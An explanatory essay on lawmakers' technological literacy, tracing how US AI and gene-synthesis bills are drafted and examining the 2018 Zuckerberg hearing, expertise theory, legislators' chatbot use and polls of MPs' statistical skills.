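# Technological literacy among legislators and the case for technically informed lawmaking on AI and biotechnology

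## How legislatures make law on AI and biotechnology

A technologically literate legislator understands a technology well enough to follow a dispute about it, ask useful questions and see how a legal text would affect it. Few legislators have technical training. *Building a 21st Century Congress*, a Harvard Belfer Center study that drew on more than 140 former members of Congress, staff, scientists, lobbyists and others, reports that lawyers and educators dominate the US House of Representatives and that far fewer members come from science or technology. Those members now vote on artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology, where the wording of one definition can decide which companies a law covers. Whether they need to understand the technology themselves, or can rely on others who understand it, depends on who does what when a legislature makes a technical law.

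### Some technical terms

An AI model is a computer program that uses a very large set of numbers to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Computers set these numbers during training, rather than programmers writing them by hand, by running the model on large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the numbers until the outputs improve. Lawmakers and companies call the most capable models at any given time "frontier models."

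Messenger RNA carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that build proteins. Some vaccines use it to make the body's cells produce a harmless piece of a virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. Gene editing changes the DNA of a living cell at a chosen spot, often with a tool named CRISPR. Gene synthesis makes DNA from chemicals to match a sequence on a computer, so a laboratory can order a gene from a supplier without having the organism it comes from. (Bills usually use the term "nucleic acid synthesis", which also covers RNA.) This concerns legislators because, according to the Belfer Center, the same technique can produce a gene for making an antimalarial drug or, potentially, a weapon such as smallpox.

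### From idea to statute

A bill on gene synthesis is a good example because nearly all of it depends on a technical process. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) in the U.S. Senate on 29 January 2026. It would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check what they are selling and to whom.

The idea of screening DNA orders was much older. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* counts among the early warnings a 2006 case in which a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the order adequately. An industry consortium promoted screening of customers and orders, but the practice stayed largely voluntary. Congress then set up a National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, with 12 members, four of them sitting legislators. The commission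 reported on 8 April 2025 with 49 recommendations for Congress, and *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) traces S. 3741 partly to one of them. At this stage the deep knowledge sits with specialists outside the members' offices, and someone has to make it readable. The Congressional Research Service, a non-partisan agency that does research for Congress, did so within nine days. Its *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025) condensed the report and matched its recommendations to bills already before Congress.

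Next, a member's personal staff decide what the bill should do, and lawyers in the Senate's drafting office, whose initials are at the top of the U.S. Senate draft of S. 3741, put it into statutory language. Those lawyers are experts in statutes but depend on others for the biology needed to write the definitions. S. 3741 applies to "covered providers", which include makers of synthesis equipment as well as sellers of DNA, according to a summary by the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. A drafter who did not know that a laboratory can buy a machine and make its own DNA might easily have left out the equipment makers. Covered providers must also screen for "sequences of concern", so somebody has to know whether a workable list of such sequences exists.

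Personal staff rarely know such things without help. Staff interviewed for the Belfer Center study called members and their teams the "ultimate generalists", and an office often starts without a specific idea. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says staff come to him saying "my boss wants to do something on AI" and give no further direction. Staff also consult executive agencies, whose employees the Belfer Center's interviewees regarded as the people with deep technical expertise, and they hear from companies. Senator Cotton's office lists Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the endorsers of S. 3741. Such firms know the process as well as anyone and have a financial interest in the bill's wording.

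Some outside groups go further and draft bills themselves. In October 2026 a draft federal AI bill that the company Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked to the press. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the leading bill then before the House. Only someone who can work out what each bill would do can make that comparison. Advocacy groups have pressed for stronger rules. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations sent Senate leaders a list of minimum requirements for any AI law, starting with binding safety standards set by government (ARI, 2026). One former staff member told the Belfer Center that about 90 percent of the material an office receives is unsolicited. Another warned that many staff do not know how to allow for bias in it, especially on subjects that do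 not split neatly by party, such as biotechnology.

S. 3741 went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. If a committee takes up a bill, its staff find witnesses, brief members and prepare questions. These staff affect the technical quality of a law more than their public profile suggests. The Belfer Center found that other offices treat them as experts who can judge technical claims, know whom to call and have some power to change the text. Committees can afford more specialised staff than members' offices can, and those staff stay longer. They can also turn to the Congressional Research Service for background and to the Government Accountability Office, the congressional audit agency, for studies of a technology. They can no longer turn to the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed in 1995. Members need narrower knowledge for a hearing, where staff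 can write the first question but only the member can notice that the witness has not answered it.

Amendments come next, often at short notice, and even small ones can change who must obey the law. In March 2026, New York amended its RAISE Act, a December 2025 law on frontier AI, to tie the definition of a "large frontier developer" to revenue of $500 million, as AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026) records. Any member can understand a revenue threshold, but technical thresholds are harder, such as the length of DNA that triggers a check on a gene synthesis order. Under a 2024 White House framework, suppliers were to screen orders of 200 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) or more, with a planned reduction to 50. The lower threshold makes it harder to avoid screening by ordering a dangerous gene in short pieces and joining them up. A legislator offered an amendment that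 changes 50 back to 200 would need to know that, or be able to ask someone who does.

Most legislators who vote on a bill on the floor neither drafted it nor sat through its hearing. They rely on a short note from staff, on party leaders, or on a trusted colleague from the committee, a habit that political scientists call cue-taking. Most of the technical demand therefore falls on the few people they follow. Many bills never reach a floor vote. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September 2026. A bill that passes one chamber must pass the other in the same words before it goes to the president.

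Even a signed statute may settle little of the technical detail. S. 3741 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write the regulations, so agency scientists and lawyers would largely decide which sequences count and how a supplier checks a customer. The 2024 framework, which rested on executive authority alone, suggests how unsettled such rules can be. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives April 2025 as the start date for its 200-nucleotide rule and October 2026 for its 50-nucleotide rule. In May 2025 a presidential order called for a replacement within 90 days. The replacement had still not appeared when *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* was published in 2026, and the paper reports that researchers said they no longer knew which guidelines applied. A new president could not cancel an agency's statutory duty by order,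 but Congress would still have to judge whether the agency had the people to carry it out and whether its rules did what the law intended.

### Congress and parliaments

In most parliamentary systems, by contrast, ministries prepare most of the bills that become law. In Britain, officials in a government department work out what a bill should do and specialist government lawyers draft it, so members of parliament first encounter the technology in a finished text. They still have to question, amend and vote on the bill, but few ever have to define an AI model from scratch. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, says in Transformer's article that civil servants play a larger part in parliamentary systems, while the American system leaves Congress to write the laws, although neither members nor staff are usually at "the bleeding edge of science".

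Congressional staff in the United States consult executive agencies before drafting bills, and Congress then leaves much of the detail to those agencies. But this delegation has become less dependable. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, noted in 2023 that the Supreme Court has limited how far agencies may make policy under broadly worded statutes, and concluded that Congress will have to legislate more often and in greater detail. If that is right, more of the technical work will fall at the drafting stage, when members' offices have the least capacity.

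### The load in 2026

Legislators in 48 US states had introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026 by June of that year, according to Transformer's article. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) later counted more than 1,500 bills in 45 states. The later count includes more bills but fewer states, which suggests that the two trackers define an AI bill differently, so both totals should be treated as approximate. The number of bills has clearly been rising, as MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counted fewer than 200 in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025.

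Most state AI bills fail. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 AI laws enacted in 29 states by 1 July, or roughly one for every twelve bills introduced, with some sessions still running. The laws range from warnings on companion chatbots (14 laws, from more than 100 bills) to limits on how health insurers use AI. Only a few deal with frontier models, an area where Illinois went furthest in 2026 with a bill requiring yearly outside audits. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, sets out the objections of a technology trade association whose members would bear the costs of regulation, including that many state bills define their subject too broadly.

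Congress has enacted far less. At the end of 2025, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed only one AI bill as law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent. But the proposals have quickly become longer and more ambitious. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, and seven weeks later they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act (*Congress moves at tech pace*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals on frontier AI as of early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, while leaving stronger state laws in force.

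| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft; Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Government safety standards; liability for developers; power to limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | No release of an advanced model without approval |
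| FRONTIER Act, revised version (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

A member choosing among these proposals must answer some partly technical questions. The SAFE AI Act would let an office in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Such a limit can be enforced only if someone can measure capability well enough. The choice between government and private testers depends on which can hire people with the necessary skills. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), discussing an earlier blueprint for rules of this kind, concluded that a testing requirement is only as binding as CAISI's staff and tools allow.

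Anyone wanting the same picture for biotechnology has to assemble it bill by bill. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* covers three bills on gene synthesis alone: S. 3741, a second that would have the federal standards institute develop technical standards for screening, and a third that combines mandatory screening with limits on what federal agencies may buy. The commission's report of April 2025 prompted a National Biotechnology Initiative Act in both chambers. Bergeson (2026) covers five bills from the second half of 2026 in three articles. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Prevent “Offshoring Biotech Industry to Communist China”* describes a Senate bill of 6 August on biotechnology investment, *Bipartisan House Bill Would Direct Secretary of Commerce* describes a House bill of 27 August on a plan for biomanufacturing, and *House Bills Targeting Chinese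 Technology in U.S. Defense Systems Would Address Biotechnology* describes three House bills of 22 October on Chinese technology with military uses. Between the first and last of these, members of both chambers proposed that the federal cybersecurity agency do more to protect biotechnology companies and genetic data, as Starks (2026) reported in *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA*. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) devote about fifteen pages of *Deterrence by Resilience* to legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI.

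There are far fewer biotechnology bills than AI bills, and they raise different issues. Many concern China, investment and supply chains, and a legislator can take a position on those with very little knowledge of biology. The gene synthesis bills are an exception because they require more of that knowledge.

### The 2018 Facebook hearing

A Senate hearing on 10 April 2018 contributed a good deal to public worry about what lawmakers know about technology. Two committees questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, after news that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on the network's users. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah asked how Facebook could "sustain a business model in which users do not pay for your service". Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads," and Hatch answered, "I see. That is great." People shared the clip widely as proof that senators did not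 know how Facebook made its money.

The official U.S. Senate (2018) transcript does not support that reading. Barely a minute earlier, Hatch had explained the business model himself. He mocked people who professed shock that Facebook and Google share user data with advertisers, and said that websites which charge nothing "extract value in some other way", which he considered fine as long as they are open about it. He seems to have asked the question as a lawyer would, to get the answer on the record before he warned against overregulation. The Washington Times (2018) reported his remarks that day as a defence of Facebook's model, and his office issued a clarification within hours, according to an update to Mediaite's *Orrin Hatch* (2018). None of this proves that Hatch understood more than the basic fact that free websites sell advertising, such as how the company targeted advertisements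 or what a privacy law should say about it.

Other moments are just as hard to interpret. When Zuckerberg spoke of the "pipes" of the internet, Senator Roger Wicker asked what the word meant. Wicker was checking a term, though the question sounds bad out of context. He had just distinguished internet service providers from companies like Facebook in an earlier question.

Five years after the 2018 hearings, the Brennan Center cited them as having revealed "lawmakers' ignorance of this technology", and used them in its case for more scientific staff in Congress. The Belfer Center was more sceptical of blaming members for not being experts, and put more weight on the staff and support agencies that Congress had allowed to shrink. Much of the questioning in 2018 took place off camera. Facebook (2018) told one senator in June that it had received more than 2,000 questions from the House and Senate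 committees, and it answered them in writing.

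## What technological literacy means for a lawmaker

Knowing a business model, knowing a piece of jargon and foreseeing the effect of a clause are different abilities, but people who call lawmakers technologically literate or illiterate often treat them as one. Orrin Hatch knew in 2018 that free websites make their money from advertising, and Roger Wicker had to ask what the internet's "pipes" were. Neither fact shows whether either senator could have judged a privacy bill. A useful definition separates six elements, five that belong to a person and one, institutional capacity, that belongs to the legislature.

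| Kind | What it consists of | Example from AI | Example from gene synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Operating a technology | Getting a summary of a bill from a chatbot | Ordering a gene on a supplier's website |
| Conceptual understanding | Knowing roughly how the technology works | Knowing what happens to a model during training | Knowing that a laboratory can join short pieces of DNA into a gene |
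| Skill with numbers and evidence | Judging what a figure or a study supports | Asking how many people answered a poll | Asking how many harmless orders a rule would flag |
| Interactional expertise | Discussing a field competently with its specialists | Finding the weak point in an engineer's account of a safety test | Finding the orders that a supplier's software would miss |
| Contributory expertise | Doing the specialist's own work | Training a model | Designing the screening software |
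| Institutional capacity | Technical knowledge the legislature can call on | A committee aide who can check a definition | An analyst who can explain a commission's report |

A person can have one of these without the next. Many people who could explain how a model learns would still accept a misleading percentage. A legislature can have high institutional capacity even if its members know little, but that capacity shrinks when experienced staff leave.

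### Interactional expertise

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, coined the terms for the two kinds of expertise. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) begins with their own field. A sociologist who studies a science usually starts out knowing nothing about it and learns enough to "interact interestingly" with the scientists, but seldom enough to contribute to their work.

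Contributory expertise does not require a degree. After the Chernobyl disaster contaminated hill farms in Cumbria, England, local sheep farmers knew things about the sheep and rainwater there that government scientists did not, but the scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans argued that the scientists needed enough interactional expertise in sheep farming to absorb what the farmers knew. A legislator who takes evidence from specialists is in much the same position as those scientists.

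Collins spent years among the physicists who were building LIGO, a detector of gravitational waves. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reprints part of an argument he had in 2000 with the project's director, Barry Barish. Barish maintained that no unknown source of noise would ruin the 4-kilometre detector, because a 40-metre prototype had already brought the noise down to the required level and the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running "power-recycled", a configuration that the large detector would need. It had not. Barish agreed that some noise could depend on the configuration, though he regarded such noise as a matter of hard work and not a fundamental obstacle. Although Collins was not a physicist, he had found the condition on which Barish's reassurance depended.

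Few members could ask a question like that at a hearing. Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in a blind question-and-answer test after nearly a decade of immersion, but the organisers had ruled out mathematical questions. Collins and Evans warn against a "lite" version of the idea, in which people claim the expertise just by using the term. They also point out that a clear explanation of a science can make readers feel they understand it when they do not. Anyone who has just read a good briefing note could make that mistake.

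A reviewer in American Scientist objected that the scheme makes sense when one specialty is plainly the relevant one, but less sense when several compete. AI bills often involve several competing specialties. A rule on testing frontier models can involve machine learning, computer security and, where the feared harm is a weapon, biology. A member who can talk fluently with experts in one of these fields may give their view too much weight.

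Collins and Evans also describe a less demanding ability, discrimination, which politicians get plenty of practice at. It means judging a claim without knowing the science behind it, by looking at whether the speaker has relevant experience, has been unreliable before, contradicts an earlier statement or stands to gain.

### Lawmakers' own use of AI

Lawmakers now talk openly about using chatbots, so there is plenty of evidence about tool use. In a Penta Group survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress and the executive branch, six in ten said they used AI at least once a day, and 27 percent said it informed their view of a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025 (Axios, *AI use surges among policymakers*, 2026). Pluribus News (2025) reported that the share of state legislative staff using AI tools in their work rose from 20 percent to 44 percent in a year.

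A much smaller poll covered only legislators. On 2 March 2026 the Gongwer-Werth Legislative Opinion Poll, a recurring anonymous survey, asked members of Ohio's General Assembly six questions about AI, and 40 of the 132 replied. Most respondents used AI in their legislative work and thought it made them more efficient, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*. But 38 percent were undecided about whether government should use more of it. Among Democrats, 73 percent chose the federal government to regulate AI, compared with 28 percent of Republicans.

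These percentages rest on very few people. They fit 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 7 percent of Democrats who preferred state regulation and the 3 percent of all respondents who thought AI should be avoided were each one person. MSN's *Ohio lawmakers grappling with how to regulate AI* (2026) left out the words "who responded" and so turned a majority of respondents into a majority of the General Assembly. A majority of 40 can be as few as 21 people, or 16 percent of the legislature. Spotting this takes skill with numbers and evidence, but no knowledge of AI. The poll also doesn't show that the undecided members were ignorant, because the pollsters asked about use and opinion without testing knowledge, and someone who understands a dispute well may still be undecided.

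Heavy use of chatbots is weak evidence that a legislator understands them. Chatbots accept ordinary language, so users need to know almost nothing about how they work, and many legislators turn to them because they are short of time. The Kansas House voted on 113 bills in two days in February 2026, and several members blamed the pace for the spread of chatbots, as Irwin (2026) reported in *Kansas lawmakers tasking AI chatbots in the Statehouse*. In South Dakota, which has the smallest state legislative staff in the country, Senator Amber Hulse had two days to find out how other states treat people who fail to report a suicide threat, and she used AI summaries to work out where to look.

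Practice does not necessarily correct a wrong idea of how the tool works, either. Representative Kent Roe of South Dakota runs all his bill drafts through the chatbot Grok. He told Hult (2026), in *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern*, that if you ask it a question ten times and nine of the answers are very similar, "you know it's doing its job". Widely differing answers would be a good reason for distrust, but similar answers from one model do not independently confirm each other, because they all come from the same training and can repeat a mistake learned there.

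John McCullough, who heads South Dakota's Legislative Research Council, had a better way to check a chatbot's answer. His office publishes the state's legal code, so he could compare the answer with the code rather than with another answer. When the chatbot cited a South Dakota law, he told it that no such law existed. It apologised and attributed the law to North Dakota, which had no such law either.

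Some users know that chatbots make mistakes but cannot tell where. In February 2026 South Dakota Representative Al Novstrup spoke for a bill to make ivermectin and hydroxychloroquine easier to get. Some people promote both drugs as COVID-19 remedies, though US regulators have not approved them for that. Novstrup told the state House, "I'm not qualified to know the answer," then read out parts of a summary by Google's AI. He was candid about this and advised his colleagues to be sceptical, but a listener who is sceptical in general still cannot tell which sentences to doubt.

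Reading the research may not be enough. Thabo Mbeki, as president of South Africa, read scientific papers on the toxicity of the drug AZT and barred public hospitals and clinics from using it to stop mothers passing HIV to their babies. Martin Weinel, whose study appears among Cardiff University's *Publications*, classed Mbeki's knowledge as "primary source knowledge", which comes from a field's literature. According to *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on the two sociologists' book, a reader with this kind of knowledge may not know what matters to the field. Mbeki treated a few maverick scientists as one side of a serious debate, and Weinel concludes that tens of thousands of babies suffered as a result.

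In summer 2026, an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida submitted a summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill. Its garbled first line included a time stamp and the words "Claude responded", which the aide had copied from the chatbot along with the answer. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, Luna replied that most staff use such tools, and no House rule forbade it. The episode suggests that nobody in the office read the line before filing it, but it does not show what Luna knows about AI or whether the amendment was sound. Likewise, an office's productive use of AI does not show that its member understands it. Representative Cleo Fields of Louisiana does not use AI at all, but his press secretary saves three or four hours a week with it.

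A lawmaker can both use AI and understand it. Representative Sean Willcott of Kansas, who had AI help write his remarks to a committee on AI, also briefed his colleagues on how chatbots work and warned that an intelligent-sounding answer may be wrong. His colleague Nick Hoheisel had learned from experience that chatbots invent material, especially about case law. In a Siena Poll, *NY Split on Pros and Cons of AI* (2026), only 56 percent of AI users among New York residents said they double-checked the results. Stephanie Sawyer Clayton, another Kansas representative, distrusts chatbots and prefers to read the testimony and work out for herself what a bill does. Reading and reasoning this way is closer to what a lawmaker needs than using a chatbot every day.

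### Three hard cases

A member who uses a chatbot every day but cannot say what training is has tool use, and perhaps a feel for the questions the chatbot answers badly, but lacks conceptual understanding. That gap matters once "training" appears in a legal text. The European Union's AI Act, in the July 2026 version set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines training data as data used to train a system "through fitting its learnable parameters", and input data as what a system receives and bases its output on. A member who thinks a chatbot learns from every conversation as it happens would expect a rule on training data to cover a constituent's letter that an aide pastes into the chatbot. Under these definitions, the letter is input data and becomes training data only if the company later uses it to adjust the model.

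A physicist voting on gene synthesis has contributory expertise, but in physics. Software that looks for matches of 50 nucleotides can raise many false alarms, because harmless relatives of a dangerous microbe share long stretches of its DNA. The physicist might wrongly conclude that false alarms would be rare by calculating the odds of a chance match. Each position in the DNA can hold one of four letters, so a stretch of 50 can take 4<sup>50</sup> forms, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, which makes an accidental match between a harmless gene and a dangerous one look practically impossible. The arithmetic is correct, but most such matches come from common descent rather than chance.

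Collins and Evans hold that scientists, as scientists, have nothing special to offer on technical decisions outside their own specialty. They add that scientists just outside a field tend to be more certain about its findings than those within it, because outsiders see only condensed accounts of the disputes. This may understate what a physicist can bring to a question about biology. In the same paper, they recognize "referred expertise", the advantage that a manager of a scientific project gets from having done research in a related science. The physicist has skill with numbers, knows how research goes wrong and could probably learn the biology quickly, but would first have to recognize the need to learn it.

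The last case is a lawyer with no technical degree who has worked on one AI bill for two years. She can read a clause better than either of the others, and by now she should understand the parts of the technology her bill touches. If she has spent those years talking with engineers, she might have some interactional expertise within a narrow field, though Collins took far longer. Talking with lobbyists instead would mostly have taught her how the industry argues.

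One could test her as Collins tested Barish. If a company's engineer tells her that a model passed its safety tests, does she ask whether the company has changed the model since? She cannot train a model or design the tests, and she may be weak on statistics. She could still have interactional expertise, since Collins claims to have acquired his without the subject's mathematics, but she would need a colleague to check the figures. She is the most literate of the three on her own bill, but she would have to start again on gene synthesis.

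### Bioliteracy and AI literacy

Staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), whose 2025 report informed the gene synthesis bill S. 3741, defined bioliteracy as understanding biology and biotechnology and being able to engage with them. In *Bioliteracy for the Age of Biology* (2024), they wrote that they want all Americans, including policymakers, to be as comfortable with biotechnology one day as they are with computers.

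That comparison sets the bar too low for lawmakers, since most people who are comfortable with computers could not explain how one works. But the staff ask more of policymakers, who should have a conceptual understanding of the "fundamental principles" of how biotechnology functions. They also apply the word to "people, personnel, or teams", which mixes a member's knowledge with institutional capacity. An office might then count as bioliterate because it employs one good adviser.

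The commission's final report separates the two somewhat better. NSCEB's *Equip the U.S. Government with Necessary Biotechnology Resources and Expertise* recommends training federal employees in the underlying science, its risks and its likely future. For Congress, it mainly recommends advisers, fellows and briefings. It adds that Congress should be "appropriately conversant in the underlying technology" but sets no standard for this.

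Published definitions of AI literacy mostly describe skills for using AI. The most widely cited one, by Long and Magerko, covers evaluating AI critically, communicating and collaborating with it, and using it as a tool at home and at work, according to the review *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education* (2025). The U.S. Department of Labor's framework for workforce agencies and colleges (2026) defines AI literacy in terms of using and evaluating AI responsibly, chiefly the generative AI found in workplaces. THE Journal's *Department of Labor Report Defines 5 Key Areas of AI Literacy* (2026) quotes this definition.

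The AI Act's definition of AI literacy covers what people need in order to deploy AI in an informed way and recognise its risks, as interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* explains. The related duty applies to organisations that provide or deploy AI, not to legislators. Since the July 2026 amendments, those organisations must still support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026). A June 2026 framework for schools goes further by insisting that pupils should learn how AI works as well as how to use it, according to the European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*.

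People can easily mistake using AI tools for AI literacy, because hundreds of legislators and their staff have a chatbot open all day and several of the standard definitions count using it as part of literacy. The same mistake is unlikely with bioliteracy, since few people ever operate a DNA synthesiser. *The AI Literacy Heptagon* (2025), a review of definitions for higher education, found that influential ones often omit legal and regulatory knowledge, which a legislator needs even if a student perhaps does not.

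### A working definition

For a lawmaker, technological literacy means knowing which questions to ask, which answers to doubt, and what a clause would do in practice. Knowing what to ask requires conceptual understanding. Knowing which answers to doubt requires some skill with numbers and evidence, along with the discrimination that Collins and Evans describe. Foreseeing the effect of a clause requires both conceptual understanding and legal sense. A member can do all this without ever using a chatbot or working in a laboratory. Most members do not need interactional expertise, though it would be valuable in the few whose lead the others follow on a bill.

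Literacy in this sense applies to one subject at a time. On S. 3741, a literate member would ask how often regulators would revise the list of "sequences of concern". If a supplier testified that its software catches every dangerous order, the member would ask whether anyone had tried ordering a gene in pieces from several suppliers. If an amendment limited the bill to companies that sell DNA, the member would notice that it no longer covered equipment makers.

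## How much lawmakers know, and how it has been measured

To learn how many legislators would notice that an amendment had removed equipment makers from the gene synthesis bill S. 3741, a researcher would have to show them the text and ask. The main studies use easier methods. Pollsters have tested British members of parliament (MPs) on probability, political scientists have asked American officials how well informed they feel, and Rutgers University in New Jersey counts the state legislators who have trained or worked in science. A legislator could do well on any one of these measures and badly on the other two.

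### Coins and dice at Westminster

The Royal Statistical Society has twice had pollsters ask British MPs for the probability of getting two heads from two tosses of a coin. Each toss has a 50 percent chance of heads, so the answer is 25 percent. Ipsos MORI asked 97 MPs in person in November and December 2011, and 40 percent got it right. Savanta ComRes asked 101 MPs online between November 2021 and January 2022, and 52 percent got it right. The most common wrong answer was 50 percent, which 45 percent of MPs gave in 2011 and 32 percent gave in the later poll, according to the society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs*.

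The society called the rise a likely improvement, but it may be due to chance. A standard error measures how far a sample's percentage typically falls from the true figure by chance. For 40 percent of 97 people it is √(0.40 × 0.60 / 97), or 5.0 points, and for 52 percent of 101 people it is also 5.0 points. The standard error of the difference is √(5.0² + 5.0²), or about 7 points, so a rise of 12 points is only 1.7 standard errors. If MPs had not improved, two random samples of this size would still differ by that much or more about 9 percent of the time. Masters, in *Behind the numbers*, allowed for each poll having reached a fair share of the 650 MPs. This narrows the uncertainty a little, but the true change could still be anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 24.

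The party figures give another reason for caution. The BBC's *What happened when MPs took a maths exam* reported that 47 percent of Conservative and 77 percent of Labour MPs answered wrongly in 2011, so about 53 and 23 percent were right. Ten years later, 50 percent of Conservatives and 53 percent of Labour MPs were right. Conservatives had not improved, and nearly all of the rise came from Labour, in samples of a few dozen MPs from each party. Three general elections had also changed the membership, so even a real rise would not show that any individual MP had learned probability. New members do not obviously explain the rise either, because in the later poll 68 percent of MPs who first took office between 2001 and 2009 were right, compared with 38 percent of those who arrived in 2019, though these groups are also small.

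The pollsters also switched from in-person interviews to an online poll, which made it easier for MPs to look up the answer or ask an aide. The 2011 poll was part of a wider survey for several sponsors, so MPs who disliked maths had no particular reason to avoid it. Ipsos' *Use of data and statistics* records that the company contacted 325 MPs and interviewed 125, of whom 97 got this question. Savanta's *Royal Statistical Society* (2022) reports that the 2021–22 sample matched the Commons by party and region, but that sample could still have contained too many MPs who like numbers.

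MPs did better than the public, by more than chance would explain. In a second *Behind the numbers* article, Masters reports that only 25 percent of 2,001 UK adults got the coin question right in December 2021, which is 27 points, or more than five standard errors, below the MPs. MPs also did better on questions about five rolls of a die (1, 3, 4, 1 and 6). Among MPs, 64 percent correctly gave the mean as 3 and 63 percent gave the most common roll as 1, compared with about a quarter of the public.

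### A positive test result

Their advantage disappeared on a harder question, the one closest to the technical disputes legislators have to settle. Savanta ComRes asked MPs to imagine testing positive for a virus on a test with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, meaning that one in every thousand people without the virus tests positive. It then asked how likely they were to have the virus. The choices were 99.9 percent, 99 percent, 1 percent, 0.01 percent, "Not enough information to know" and "Don't know".

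The correct answer was that there is not enough information, which 16 percent of MPs chose, compared with 15 percent of the public. Picking at random among the five answers other than "Don't know" would give the correct one 20 percent of the time, so MPs as a group did no better than guessing. A few of the 16 percent may have chosen the correct answer only because they did not know and preferred not to say so.

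The question leaves out how common the virus is and how many infections the test misses. Suppose the test detects 80 percent of infections and 100,000 people take it. The table shows the results when the virus is fairly common and when it is rare.

| Out of 100,000 people tested | 1 in 50 infected | 1 in 10,000 infected |
|---|---|---|
| People with the virus | 2,000 | 10 |
| Of these, people who test positive | 1,600 | 8 |
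| People without the virus | 98,000 | 99,990 |
| Of these, people who test positive | 98 | 100 |
| Chance that a person who tests positive has the virus | 1,600 / 1,698 = 94% | 8 / 108 = 7% |

The test is the same in both columns, and so is the false-positive rate. But when the virus is rare, the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick ones. In general, if *p* is the share of people with the virus, *s* the share of infections that the test detects and *f* the false-positive rate, the chance that someone with a positive result is infected is

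*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The tempting answer, 99.9 percent, is the share of people *without* the virus who correctly test negative. It would be the right answer here only if about 55 percent of the people taking the test had the virus.

Screening DNA orders involves the same arithmetic. If 1 order in 100,000 is dangerous, software that catches every dangerous order but wrongly flags 1 harmless order in 100 will flag about 1,000 harmless orders for each dangerous one, and somebody at the supplier has to check them all. A legislator who hears "99 percent accurate" and asks nothing further will badly underestimate that work. Software that searches chatbot conversations for people trying to make a weapon has the same problem, since nearly all users are harmless.

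The virus question tests numerical skill, which legislators need, but nothing else. Masters concedes that statistical thinking is hard to assess with a few short questions. The results are also becoming out of date, since the 2024 general election brought hundreds of new members into the Commons.

### How informed officials feel

Asking people to rate their own knowledge is easier than testing them, and less likely to annoy them. The 2011 poll of MPs gives some idea of how far to trust self-ratings, because Ipsos MORI asked MPs how confident they were with numbers as well as testing them. While 77 percent said they were confident, only 40 percent answered the coin question correctly. Even if the other 23 percent all got it wrong, at least 37 percent of MPs said they were confident but failed the question.

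The largest study of this kind on AI covers local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports a survey of elected officials from US counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls such officials, drew a random sample for each of two rounds. It collected 524 complete responses in April and May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in May and June 2023, about six months after. Officials rated how far they agreed that they would feel "adequately informed" if they had to make decisions about AI in their position. Across the two rounds, 54 percent did not feel adequately informed.

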